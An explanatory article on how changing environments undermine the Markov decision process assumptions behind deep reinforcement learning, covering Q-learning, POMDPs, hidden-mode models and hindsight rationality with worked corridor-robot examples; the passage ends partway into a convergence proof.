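# Why changing environments strain the Markov decision process in deep reinforcement learning

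## What a Markov decision process assumes

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns to act by trial and error. The agent takes an action, receives a number called a reward, enters a new situation and acts again. Over many rounds it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Researchers have used the method to train programs that play games, move robot limbs and time traffic lights.

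Proving anything about a reinforcement learning program requires a model of the environment it acts in. The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which came out of operations research in the 1950s. An MDP assumes, among other things, that the rules by which the environment responds to an action stay the same over time. Deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, adopted both the model and this assumption. Streets, factories and markets do not follow fixed rules, so it matters exactly what the assumption is and which results depend on it.

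### The model and its main theorem

An MDP has five parts, $(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, P, r, \gamma)$. $\mathcal{S}$ is a set of states and $\mathcal{A}$ a set of actions. The transition rule $P(s'|s,a)$ gives the probability that the next state is $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, and the reward rule $r(s,a)$ gives the expected reward for doing so. The discount factor $\gamma$, where $0 \le \gamma < 1$, sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as the same reward now.

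A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow, $G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$, and the value function $v_\pi(s)$ is the expected return if the agent starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. Similarly, the value of a state and action together is the expected return if the agent takes $a$ in $s$ and then follows $\pi$. The agent's task is to find a policy whose value is as high as possible.

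That search looks hopeless, since a policy could in principle depend on everything that has happened so far. The Bellman optimality equation cuts it down. Write $Q^*(s,a)$ for the best return achievable after taking $a$ in $s$. Then

$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a').$$

The value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, $Q^*(s,a)$, is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, assuming the best choices from then on. The value of a state, $V^*(s)$, is the largest $Q^*(s,a)$ among the actions available there.

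*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives an example small enough to solve by hand. From a starting state, the agent picks one of two actions. Action 1 leads to a good state with probability $p$ and to a bad one otherwise; action 2 swaps these probabilities. The good state gives a reward of 1, the bad state gives 0, and both lead back to the start. If the agent's policy reaches the good state with probability $q$, the starting state has value $\gamma q/(1-\gamma^2)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $p = 0.7$, this is 3.32 for action 1 and 1.42 for action 2. The agent should always take action 1 if $p$ is above one half and action 2 if it is below. This solution assumes that $p$ stays fixed.

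More generally, Grand-Clément proves that every MDP with finitely many states and actions and discounted rewards has a deterministic, stationary policy that is optimal from every starting state. The notes call this the "fundamental theorem of MDPs." A deterministic policy always picks the same action in a given state, and a stationary policy depends only on the current state, not on the time or the past.

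The proof has two steps, and both rely on the assumption of fixed rules. The first treats the right-hand side of the Bellman equation as an operation on a table of guessed values. Applying it to two different tables shrinks the largest gap between them to at most $\gamma$ times its size, because an average of gaps cannot exceed the largest gap. The second step repeats the operation, which therefore moves any starting table towards a single answer. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026) show in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* that, for rewards between 0 and 1 and a sensible starting table, the error after $k$ rounds is at most $\gamma^k/(1-\gamma)$. To bring the error within 0.01, 66 rounds are enough at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 917 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

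Second, if the agent picks the best action in each state according to that final table, no policy with a memory can do better. If the agent takes any action and then receives the value $V^*$ of the state it reaches, its expected discounted return is at most the $V^*$ of the state it left. Applying this bound over $k$ steps leaves a remainder that goes to zero with $\gamma^k$. The same table serves as the bound at step 5 and at step 5,000 only because $P$ and $r$ are the same at both. Padakandla, Prabuchandran and Bhatnagar (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Environments*, rest the theorem on two assumptions, bounded rewards and functions $P$ and $R$ that do not vary over time. They point out that without the second assumption, a stationary policy may no longer be optimal.

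### "Markov" and "stationary"

These two words attach to four different things, and arguments about changing environments often go wrong by sliding from one to another.

Under the Markov property, once the current state and action are known, earlier history adds no information about the next state and reward. The state must therefore contain everything from the past that still matters. The transition and reward rules can still change over time. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers MDPs that run for a fixed number of steps and have a separate transition rule $P_h$ and reward rule $r_h$ for each step $h$. The rules at step 3 can differ from those at step 4, but an agent that knows the step, state and action still gains nothing from the history.

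A stationary environment is one whose rules do not depend on when the agent acts. *Quantum reinforcement learning in dynamic environments* (2025) writes the rules with a time index, as $p_t$ and $r_t$, and the environment is stationary if the index can be dropped. An environment can be stationary without being Markov. Suppose a door opens only when a robot has pressed a button on two successive steps, and the state records only the robot's position. The rule for the door never changes, but the robot's position and action are not enough to predict whether it will open.

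*A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) formally defines an MDP as having fixed states, actions, rewards and transitions. Other writers also use the term for versions in which these can change over time, adding "non-stationary" or "time-inhomogeneous" in front. Below, "MDP" without an adjective means the fixed version.

A stationary policy is a fixed rule for how an agent acts, and an agent can follow one even while its environment changes. A robot that turns left at every junction keeps the same policy when builders move the walls. Conversely, an agent that is still learning changes its policy even if its environment never changes. The best policy may also depend on how much time is left, even in a stationary environment. Suppose an agent can collect a reward of 1 where it stands or use one step to walk to a spot where it can collect 5. With two steps left it should walk,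 and with one step left it should take the 1, although the state and rules are the same in both cases. This is why *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (2026) guarantees a time-independent optimal policy only for fixed transition rules and an infinite, discounted future.

The stationary distribution belongs to environment and policy jointly. Fix both, and the states form a chain with transition probabilities $P_\pi(s'|s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)P(s'|s,a)$. A distribution $\nu$ over states is stationary if one step of the chain leaves it unchanged:

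$$\nu(s') = \sum_s \nu(s)\,P_\pi(s'|s).$$

Roughly, $\nu$ gives the long-run share of time the agent spends in each state. Belomestny and colleagues assume that the chain is ergodic, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other and does not go round in a fixed cycle. The chain then has exactly one such distribution and settles into it. A fixed environment and a fixed policy do not guarantee this. In Grand-Clément's three-state example, the agent is at the start on every even step and never on an odd one, so its long-run share of time there is one half, but the probability of finding it there alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

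Conversely, $\nu$ can stay the same when the environment changes. It depends on $P$ and $\pi$ but not on $r$, so if only the rewards change, a robot with a fixed policy visits the same rooms in the same proportions and earns different rewards. The robot with the two-press button may also settle into steady proportions, although its position is not a Markov state. The stationary distribution matters most when a policy is judged by its average reward per step, which is then the average of $r$ over $\nu$ and $\pi$, but the theorem about discounted rewards does not need it.

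### Actions that take time

In an MDP every action lasts one step. Crossing a building and calling a taxi do not, and for such cases there is the semi-Markov decision process, or semi-MDP, in which an action runs for a variable number of steps. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, list what it consists of: states, actions, an expected discounted reward for each state and action, and a joint distribution of the next state and the time taken to get there. If an action begun in $s$ ends in $s'$ after $k$ steps with probability $P(s',k|s,a)$, the Bellman equation becomes

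$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} P(s',k|s,a)\,\gamma^k\, V^*(s') \Big],$$

where $R(s,a)$ is the discounted reward the agent expects to collect while the action is still running. When $k$ is always 1 this is the ordinary equation again.

The factor $\gamma^k$ is inside the sum because the duration $k$ is random. Suppose reaching a room is worth 10 and $\gamma = 0.9$. A route that always takes two steps is worth 8.1, and a route that takes one or six steps with equal probability is worth 7.16. Using the second route's average duration of 3.5 steps would give 6.92, which is wrong, so the agent needs the whole distribution of durations.

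Semi-MDPs often arise inside ordinary MDPs. In *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026), the agent chooses freely only in certain states and follows a fixed policy everywhere else, and $k$ is the time until its next choice. Sutton and colleagues prove that choosing among any fixed set of options in an MDP also gives a semi-MDP, where options are reusable skills that the agent picks as if they were single actions. The Markov property then holds from one decision to the next, but not necessarily at the steps in between. For example, a robot arm halfway through a movement may be picking an object up or putting it down, and its position alone does not determine which. In a semi-MDP, the distribution of times between decisions must also stay fixed. If snow makes a road slower, the semi-MDP changes even though the road still leads to the same town.

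### Q-learning and its deep version

All of this supposes that someone knows $P$ and $r$. A learning agent usually does not. Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, gets round this by keeping a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$ and correcting one entry after each step. The agent takes $a$ in $s$, receives $r$, arrives in $s'$ and updates

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \,\big].$$

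The step size $\alpha$ sets how far the entry moves toward the target. Suppose the old estimate is 2, the reward is 1, the best estimate at the next state is 3, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The target is $1 + 0.9 \times 3 = 3.7$, and the entry moves a tenth of the way there, to 2.17. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes picks at random to keep trying alternatives; Sutton and colleagues had it pick at random one time in ten. For a semi-MDP, they replace $\gamma$ with $\gamma^k$ and let $r$ be the total discounted reward collected along the way. In a finite MDP, the table converges to $Q^*$ if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and the step sizes shrink on a suitable schedule.

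The target contains another entry of the same table, so the agent corrects one estimate using another. This is called bootstrapping.

A table needs one entry for every state and action, which is out of the question if the state is a camera image. Deep Q-learning puts a neural network $q_\phi(s,a)$ in its place, with adjustable weights $\phi$, and this network can give an estimate even for states the agent has never met. The best-known version, the deep Q-network or DQN, reached the level of a professional games tester across 49 Atari games in 2015. Its training, as *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) sets it out, minimises

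$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s') \sim \mathcal{D}} \Big[ \big( r + \gamma \max_{a'} q_{\phi'}(s',a') - q_\phi(s,a) \big)^2 \Big].$$

This formula introduces a replay buffer, $\mathcal{D}$, and a target network, with weights $\phi'$. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that both make training more stable. The replay buffer stores past transitions, from which the algorithm draws training examples at random. It usually has a fixed size, and once it is full, each new transition replaces the oldest. Random sampling helps because successive steps of one run resemble each other, and training a network on them in order works badly. The target network is a copy of the main network that the algorithm refreshes only occasionally. If the targets came from the network being trained, they would shift with every update, but the copy keeps them fixed between refreshes. Other deep methods train a network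 that outputs the policy itself and make actions more likely when they turned out better than expected, and many methods train both kinds of network.

Deep learning researchers also use "non-stationary" to describe changes that occur even when the environment is fixed. *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) distinguishes two forms. The agent's data shift because its own improving policy generates them, and its targets shift because they come from its own changing estimates. Neither involves a change in $P$ or $r$. If $P$ or $r$ does change, the replay buffer also becomes a problem, because an old transition is useful only if the same action in the same state would still have the same result.

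### Two corridors

A single toy problem will serve to compare what different methods do when the rules change. A robot carries parcels across a building, one per trip, and at the entrance it chooses between corridor A and corridor B. A trip through A succeeds with probability 0.8 and a trip through B with probability 0.4. Success pays 1, failure pays 0, and either way the robot is back at the entrance for its next trip. So there is one state and there are two actions. At some trip $\tau$, which nobody announces, the two probabilities swap:

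| | Before trip $\tau$ | From trip $\tau$ on |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor A succeeds | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Corridor B succeeds | 0.4 | 0.8 |

In this form, the swap is in the reward rule. Adding two states, "delivered" and "stuck", would move it to the transition rule, and the odds would be the same. The robot faces an ordinary MDP both before and after $\tau$. Researchers call this kind of environment piecewise-stationary, meaning that it stays fixed between a limited number of abrupt changes. Padakandla and colleagues describe such environments as a family of MDPs with random change points that the agent does not see.

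If the trip number and the value of $\tau$ are known, the robot's past trips don't help predict the next one. But the robot's state includes neither number and is "at the entrance" both before and after the swap. A robot that always takes A follows a stationary policy and is always in the same state. It can observe the swap only through more frequent parcel failures, and one in five parcels already failed in corridor A before the swap.

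## What counts as a changing environment, and whether a larger state removes the change

The corridor robot's building does not fit the MDP, because the success rates swap at trip $\tau$. The usual fix is to index the rules by time. *Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lecarpentier and Rachelson, 2019) defines a non-stationary MDP as one with a separate transition rule $P_t(s'|s,a)$ and reward rule $r_t(s,a)$ for each time step $t$.

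The values then need the index as well:

$$Q_t^*(s,a) = r_t(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P_t(s'|s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q_{t+1}^*(s',a').$$

In a fixed MDP, the same table appears on both sides of this equation, but here the table for step $t$ depends on the table for step $t+1$, and so on without end. Chen and Allen (2025), in *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning*, prove that with finitely many states and actions and bounded rewards, a deterministic optimal policy still exists. The policy has a separate rule for each time step, so the best action in a given state can change over time. They compute it by working backwards from a distant horizon, which requires knowing the environment's rules at every future step, and a robot on trip 10 does not know the rules for trip 11.

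The definition also lets the rules change arbitrarily from step to step. Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning*, point out that arbitrary change gives an agent no consistent signal to learn from. Choi, Zhang and Yeung (2004), in *Reinforcement learning in episodic non-stationary markovian environments*, note that without prior knowledge the problem can be unsolvable in the worst case. So researchers restrict the kind of change they allow.

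### Kinds of change

Khetarpal and colleagues sort changing environments by scope and by driver. The scope is what changes, which can include the states, the actions, the transition and reward rules, and what the agent observes. An online shop that adds products changes the set of actions. A scratch on a robot's camera changes what the robot observes but not the rooms themselves.

Environments can also change in different ways over time. Drift is gradual change, usually defined by a Lipschitz condition. If $f(i,t)$ is a rule applied to input $i$ at time $t$, the condition requires $|f(i,t) - f(i,t')|$ to be at most $C|t-t'|$ for some constant $C$. For example, if corridor A's success rate moves by less than 0.001 a trip, an estimate that was right 100 trips ago is off by less than 0.1 now. Lecarpentier and Rachelson impose the same condition on transitions, measuring change with the Wasserstein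 distance. This distance depends on both how much probability moves and how far, so a robot stopping a metre short counts as a smaller change than a robot ending up on another floor.

The swap at $\tau$ violates any such condition with a small $C$, since the success rate falls by 0.4 in one trip. Changes can also recur, as in Khetarpal and colleagues' example of a taxi driver whose traffic and customers change with the morning rush, lunch hour and evening rush every day.

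The driver is whatever brings the change about. Khetarpal and colleagues distinguish four cases, here with examples from the corridors:

| Driver | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary | The rules may vary, but their expected values are the same at all times | Before every trip, a coin toss decides which corridor is clear |
| Passive | The rules change whatever the agent does | Builders close a corridor on a date of their own choosing |
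| Active | The agent's actions change the rules | The robot's wheels wear down the floor of the corridor it uses most |
| Hybrid | Some changes depend on the agent's actions and others do not | The wheels wear down the floor, and the builders come too |

The "passive" category includes both changes that follow the clock and hidden events, which are quite different for an agent. A robot with a clock can predict a crowd that fills corridor A every day at noon, but the clock does not help it predict a trolley that someone occasionally leaves there. Min and Russo (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning*, trace a confusion of terms to this difference. A bandit is a problem with actions and rewards but only one state, like the robot's. In probability theory, a process is non-stationary if it differs predictably between times, for example if rewards are lower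 at night. Researchers who study bandits call one non-stationary if some hidden condition may differ from one step to the next, even if nobody could predict how.

The amount of change is a poor guide to how much trouble it causes. Min and Russo simulated two actions whose average rewards shared a fast fluctuation, on a time scale of 10 steps. Each average reward also had its own slower fluctuation, on a time scale of 50. Both changed constantly, but which action was better changed only five times in 1,000 steps. When Min and Russo varied the two time scales, the losses of the algorithms they tested depended on the individual fluctuations, not the shared one. Likewise, if rain slows both corridors equally, the robot should choose the same one as before.

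### An environment that both changes and does not

All these categories depend on being able to tell whether the rules change. Liu, Kuang and Van Roy (2023), in *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits*, show that the usual definition is not enough to decide this. In their example, action 1 gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 at every step and otherwise gives 0. The success rate of action 2 is redrawn at every step as either 0 or 1, with equal probability.

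If we treat the rate just drawn as the reward rule for action 2, the rule changes on about half of all steps and the environment is non-stationary. But we can equally say that action 2 gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, in which case the rule never changes. Both descriptions produce the same rewards with the same probabilities, so an agent could not learn from experience which is right.

The choice of description matters when measuring an agent's performance. An oracle that sees each draw before it acts takes action 2 when the rate is 1 and action 1 otherwise, and earns $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.9$ a step on average. An agent that cannot see the draw earns 0.5 on average from action 2, whatever has happened before, so it cannot beat the 0.8 from action 1. Dynamic regret, the reward lost against such an oracle, therefore grows by an average of 0.1 a step even for the best possible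 agent. It reaches about 100 after 1,000 steps, although no learning could have reduced it.

Liu and colleagues also consider a version in which the rate is redrawn at each step only with probability $q$ and otherwise stays the same. Past experience can then be useful if $q$ is small enough. Suppose a long time has passed since the agent last tried action 2. Trying it earns 0.5 on average where action 1 would have earned 0.8, a loss of 0.3. Half the time the try succeeds, which shows that the current rate is 1, and the agent can then stay with action 2 until its first failure. Each further try succeeds with probability $1 - q/2$, so there are $2/q$ of them on average, and together they earn $0.4/q - 1$ more than action 1 would have. Since the first try succeeds only half the time, the expected gain is half of that minus the loss of 0.3, or $0.2/q - 0.8$. Trying action 2 therefore increases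 the expected reward only if $q$ is below a quarter. Above that, the agent does best by always taking action 1, even though the hidden rate keeps changing.

Liu and colleagues repair the definition by referring only to rewards, not to reward rules. A bandit is stationary if, for any sequence of actions, the resulting sequence of rewards has the same probability distribution whichever distinct time steps the actions are taken at, and non-stationary otherwise. They prove that two bandits that give every agent the same distribution of experiences are either both stationary or both non-stationary. Under this definition, the original example is stationary, because action 2 produces independent coin tosses whenever it is taken. With $q = 0.1$ the bandit is non-stationary, because two tries of action 2 both succeed with probability 0.475 if they are one step apart, but with probability close to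 0.25 if they are 100 steps apart.

An algorithm that tries to track every change in the hidden rate can do badly. *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2022) gives an example in which a player chooses between two coins at each step and earns a dollar for each head. The first coin lands heads 99% of the time. The second comes from a bag of coins that always land heads or always land tails, and at each step it has a 99% chance of being replaced by another from the bag. Thompson sampling, a widely used algorithm, draws a plausible success rate for each action from its current beliefs and takes the action with the higher draw. It tosses the second coin at least 49.5% of the time, even though what it learns about that coin is almost always out of date by the next step. It earns at most 75 cents a step on average, against 99 cents for always tossing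 the first coin.

### Putting the clock in the state

The same environment can have fixed or changing rules depending on how one describes it, so perhaps there is always a suitable description in which the rules are fixed. The argument for this has four steps.

1. If the rules change, something determines what they are at each moment, either the time or some condition in the world.
2. Add that something to the state. The rules for moving between these larger states do not change.
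3. The larger problem is therefore an ordinary MDP and has a stationary optimal policy.
4. An agent can learn this policy with the usual methods.

With time as the addition, the larger state is the pair $(s,t)$ and the new transition rule is

$$\hat P\big((s',t+1)\,\big|\,(s,t),a\big) = P_t(s'|s,a).$$

A single rule $\hat P$ has replaced the list of rules $P_t$, and the theorem about stationary policies still holds. The larger problem has infinitely many states if it goes on forever, but the proof works for tables of bounded values of any length. A policy that depends on $(s,t)$ is stationary in the larger problem, though it is the same list of time-specific rules as before.

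Adding time to the state leaves the agent unable to learn from a single run. Lecarpentier and Rachelson regard the addition as trivial if the agent can repeat the same episode many times, but in a single run "no exploration is allowed along the temporal axis." The state "at the entrance on trip 500" occurs once. The robot takes one corridor, receives 1 or 0, and never sees that state again. If its table starts at zero, Q-learning with a step size of 0.1 moves the entry to about 0.1 after a success, and no later decision uses it. The convergence result for Q-learning assumes that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, but here it tries one action once in each state. After 2,000 trips, the robot has one result for each of 2,000 states and none for trip 2,001.

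A neural network that receives $t$ as an input would still produce an estimate for trip 2,001, but only by treating that trip as similar to earlier ones or by continuing some trend. This is reasonable if the rules drift slowly, but it fails if they change abruptly without warning. Any accuracy in the estimate therefore comes from an assumption about how the environment changes, not from including time in the state.

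Adding the time to the state does help if time repeats. Chen and Allen tested a small grid world whose rules depended on the step within an episode, with the count restarting at 0 in each new episode. Ordinary Q-learning failed to find the best route, but a version with time-indexed values found it. That version needs more memory and data. A table for 25 cells and 4 actions has 100 entries, but with a separate copy for each of 100 steps it has 10,000, and the agent can update each entry at most once per episode. Choi and colleagues show that the same method works for environments that change periodically. If the corridors follow a daily timetable, the robot can include the hour of the day in its state, and each of the 24 values recurs every day. This requires the robot to know the length of the cycle and each day to resemble the next.

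### Putting the hidden cause in the state

The alternative is to add the cause of the change to the state. For the robot, that is a single bit that records whether the swap has happened. The larger problem has two states instead of infinitely many, and each can last for many trips, but the robot cannot see the bit.

A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, is a problem in which the agent receives only partial information about the state. It has the usual states, actions and fixed rules, plus a rule giving the probability of each observation in each state. Khetarpal and colleagues show that any MDP with changing transitions and rewards is equivalent to a POMDP in which the agent observes $s$ and the time is a hidden part of the state. They also assert the converse, arguing that an observation and a time together identify the state. This seems true only for a single completed run. Before the run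 starts, two different hidden states may be possible for the same observation at the same time, and then no single rule $P_t$ predicts what comes next without the earlier history.

The best an agent can do in a POMDP is to keep a belief, which is a probability for each possible hidden state given everything it has observed. Suppose the robot knows both sets of success rates and knows that before each trip there is a 1% chance of the swap, if it has not already happened. Let $b$ be its belief, just before a trip through A, that the swap has happened. If the trip fails, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

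$$b' = \frac{0.6\,b}{0.6\,b + 0.2\,(1-b)}.$$

If the robot starts out certain that the swap has not happened, four successive failures in corridor A raise its belief in a swap to 3%, 11%, 29% and then 55%. After the fourth failure, the robot should take corridor B. When A is still good, four failures in a row happen by chance one time in 625.

The belief $b$ works as a state. Once the robot knows $b$, earlier history adds nothing, the rule for updating $b$ never changes, and similar beliefs recur. In this sense the larger state has removed the change. But the robot started out knowing the two success rates after the swap and the 1% chance, which it could not have learned from experience before the swap happened. If it is uncertain about these numbers, they also become part of the hidden state, and the problem becomes a Bayes-adaptive MDP.

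Planning with beliefs also takes more computation. With two hidden states a belief is one number, but with 1,000 it is a list of 999 numbers, so a planner has to find good actions across a continuous space with 999 dimensions. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that planning in a POMDP over a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete, and most computer scientists believe PSPACE-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones. An agent can remember its history instead of computing beliefs, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially. With two corridors and two outcomes, there are about a million after ten trips. Khetarpal and colleagues observe that when the hidden part of the state is time and the change follows no pattern, the best action may depend on an unlimited stretch of history.

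### Hidden modes

Adding a bit to the state worked because there were only two sets of rules. Choi, Yeung and Zhang (1999), in *An Environment Model for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, also assume a small number of sets of rules, which they call modes. In their hidden-mode MDP, each mode is an ordinary MDP, and the environment moves between modes according to fixed probabilities. The agent sees the state but not the mode. For example, an elevator serves a morning rush, an evening rush and quiet periods, but its controller is not told which of these is under way.

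Hidden-mode MDPs are a special case of POMDPs with far fewer transition probabilities, because switches between modes depend neither on the agent's action nor on the visible state. With 3 modes, 10 states and 4 actions, a hidden-mode MDP has 400 transition probabilities in each mode and 9 for switching between modes, or 1,209 in all. A general POMDP with the same 30 combinations of mode and state has 3,600. Choi, Zhang and Yeung (2001), in *Solving Hidden-Mode Markov Decision Problems*, report that algorithms made for hidden-mode MDPs are also more efficient than general POMDP algorithms applied to the same problem.

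The model is useful because modes recur. The dissertation *Reinforcement learning in nonstationary environments* observes that an agent that keeps updating one estimate has no memory of earlier conditions. Such an agent must relearn the morning rush every day, whereas an agent with one model per mode only has to recognise which mode it is in.

It matters both that there are few modes and that they recur. The agent has to be told the number of modes, and it must pass through each one often enough to learn its rules. The swap in the corridors happens only once, so a robot that had never experienced the second mode would have no model of it to recognise and would have to learn from scratch just when the method should help. If every condition is new, there are as many modes as time steps, which is equivalent to adding the clock to the state.

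### The big world hypothesis

Even if a full description of the state exists and its rules never change, an agent might be too small to use it. In 2024, Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton proposed the big world hypothesis, which holds that in many problems the environment is orders of magnitude larger than the agent. Amii, the Canadian research institute where Javed presented the idea, concludes in its announcement *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023) that such an agent cannot represent the optimal value function or policy even with unlimited data.

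A fixed world can look like a changing one to an agent with little memory. Suppose the building goes through 1,000 conditions, each lasting 100 trips, in an order that repeats forever. In half of them corridor A succeeds with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.4, and in the other half these probabilities are reversed. This is a fixed MDP if the state includes the position in the cycle. A robot that could store the whole order would succeed on 80% of trips on average. A robot with room for only one estimate per corridor averages 60% if it settles on a fixed choice. If it keeps updating its estimates and takes no more than 10 trips to correct itself after each change, it averages at least 76%. Continued learning helps even though the MDP is fixed, because the robot can use its small memory for what matters at present.

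Khetarpal and colleagues find this view realistic for people too, since most of the change a person experiences comes from living among a vast number of others whose behaviour changes for reasons that person may not know.

*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts the big world hypothesis with the platonic representation hypothesis of Huh and colleagues, according to which large networks trained on different data converge on a shared representation of reality. If so, an agent with enough varied training might learn the process that generates its world and then need no further learning in new parts of it. Neither hypothesis covers all problems. The rules of a board game fit into a few lines of code, while the conditions of a city's streets are too complex for any agent to represent in full. For many problems in between, which hypothesis applies depends on how large agents become.

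Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, try to make the hypothesis hold for agents of every size. They treat the agent as a program running inside its environment. One such environment could be Conway's Game of Life, a grid where each cell's colour depends on its eight neighbours and suitable patterns can carry out any computation. The agent occupies a finite part of an environment that can always contain more. They prove that it faces a POMDP with infinitely many states, and that its size limits it however large it is.

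They also conclude that an agent that stops learning is suboptimal, but this depends on their chosen objective, which they call interactivity. It rewards behaviour that grows more complex while remaining predictable from the agent's past. In their experiments, they measure it as the reduction in prediction error compared with a copy of the agent that has stopped learning, so an agent that stops learning scores zero by construction. Their proof that embedded agents are limited does not depend on this objective, but it does not show how much ordinary reward an agent loses when it stops learning in a given environment.

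### Giving up the MDP

Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, argue that research on agents that go on learning should abandon the MDP, along with three habits that go with it. They list four foundations of the field:

- The model is an MDP, usually with the further assumption that the agent can always get back to where it was.
- The goal is to produce a finished object such as a policy or value function, after which training ends and testing begins.
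- The measure of success is the expected sum of rewards.
- The benchmarks are episodic, which means that they restart again and again.

The four support one another. Someone who wants a finished policy needs a setting in which a best policy exists, which an MDP provides, and restarts let researchers estimate the expected reward by averaging. The field's best-known successes, including the Atari results and Bowling's own poker program DeepStack, rely on all four.

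They argue that if learning should continue, there should be no fixed policy at which it could end. An agent in the real world also cannot go back to an earlier state, just as readers cannot go back to the state they were in before reading a sentence, so it cannot average over repeated runs. They add that a POMDP would not solve the problem, because it usually comes with the same assumptions about the environment.

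They replace the MDP with a history process. A history is the sequence of all actions and observations so far. The environment can be any function that takes a history and the next action and gives a probability for each possible observation. The agent sorts histories into its own finite set of states and has a set $\Pi$ of policies that act on those states. At each step, a learning rule $\sigma$ picks a policy from $\Pi$ based on the history.

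This departs from the MDP less than it appears to, because any history process is an MDP with fixed rules if the state is the whole history. But no history occurs twice in one run, so the agent never returns to a state, like the robot with the clock in its state. The disagreement is over whether to assume that states are few and that they recur, and Bowling and Elelimy assume neither.

Without those assumptions no learner can promise to find the best policy, so they need another standard, and they take it from game theory. Hindsight rationality asks whether the agent, looking back, would have done better by changing its behaviour in some systematic way. A deviation $\phi$ is a rule that replaces each policy the agent picks with another one. The regret for not having applied it is

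$$\rho(\phi) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left( \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=t}^{t+H}\gamma^{i-t} r_i \,\Big|\, \phi(\sigma), h_t\Big] - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=t}^{t+H}\gamma^{i-t} r_i \,\Big|\, \sigma, h_t\Big] \right).$$

Here $h_t$ is the history the agent actually had at step $t$, and $H$ is a number of steps large enough that later rewards hardly count. Each term compares the rewards the agent would expect from that point on if it did and did not apply the deviation. An agent is hindsight rational for a set of deviations if this regret tends to zero for every deviation in the set, in any environment. The simplest deviations replace every choice with one fixed policy.

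Suppose only the immediate reward counts, the corridor robot always chooses A, and the swap comes after 1,000 trips. Its regret against the deviation "always choose B" is zero at trip 2,000, because it gained as much relative to B before the swap as it lost afterwards. By trip 10,000 its average regret is 0.32 per trip, and it approaches 0.4. So the robot is not hindsight rational.

However, hindsight rationality is only as strong a standard as its set of deviations. If the corridors swap every 1,000 trips forever, the same stubborn robot's regret tends to zero against both "always A" and "always B", even though it earns 0.6 a trip and a robot that noticed the swaps would earn nearly 0.8. Detecting this shortfall requires policies in $\Pi$ that can react to recent failures, so the agent's own states must record those failures. Hindsight rationality therefore still requires deciding what to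 put in the state.

One objection that Bowling and Elelimy answer is that nobody can know what reward a deviation would have earned, since the agent did not follow it. They reply that the agent can estimate this reward if its choices are sufficiently random. For example, if the robot randomly takes corridor B on one trip in ten, it can estimate the reward for always taking B by counting each result from B ten times. This requires the agent to keep taking actions that it estimates to be worse.

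Another objection is that an agent that had deviated earlier would have met different situations later. By design, the measure compares the agent with its deviations only in the situations the agent actually reached. Its proponents reply that the measure still has a clear meaning, which is how much the agent would prefer to have deviated in the circumstances it found itself in, and that some existing reinforcement learning methods make the same choice. The reply is fair, but the choice has a drawback. If the robot carelessly breaks a wheel on trip 100, the comparisons at that trip and shortly before it reflect the damage. After that, the measure compares the robot only with other ways of behaving with a broken wheel, and the average regret from the accident goes to zero as the number of trips grows.

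Bowling and Elelimy concede the objection that their measure does not rank agents. Two agents in the same environment act differently and so reach different situations, and lower regret in one set of situations does not make an agent better than another with higher regret elsewhere. They think that a partial ordering may be possible, and that leaderboards may have to go back to expected discounted reward. This is a large concession because the field mostly measures progress by comparing algorithms on shared benchmarks. A researcher can use hindsight rationality to establish that an agent makes good use of the situations it reaches, but still needs another measure to choose between two such agents.

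## Why convergence proofs fail and what repairing a solution costs

Bowling and Elelimy would give up the MDP, but the proofs for commonly used algorithms are about MDPs. For Q-learning, the proof shows that the agent's table of estimates converges to $Q^*$. Going through it step by step shows where it depends on fixed rules and how much of it still holds without them.

### Where the Q-learning proof uses fixed rules

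Each Q-learning update uses a single reward and a single next state, the ones the agent happened to get. Csáji and Monostori (2008), in *Value Function Based Reinforcement Learning in Changing Markovian Environments*, split the target of the update into an average and the noise around it:

$$Q_{t+1}(s,a) = (1-\alpha_t)\,Q_t(s,a) + \alpha_t\big[(KQ_t)(s,a) + W_t(s,a)\big].$$

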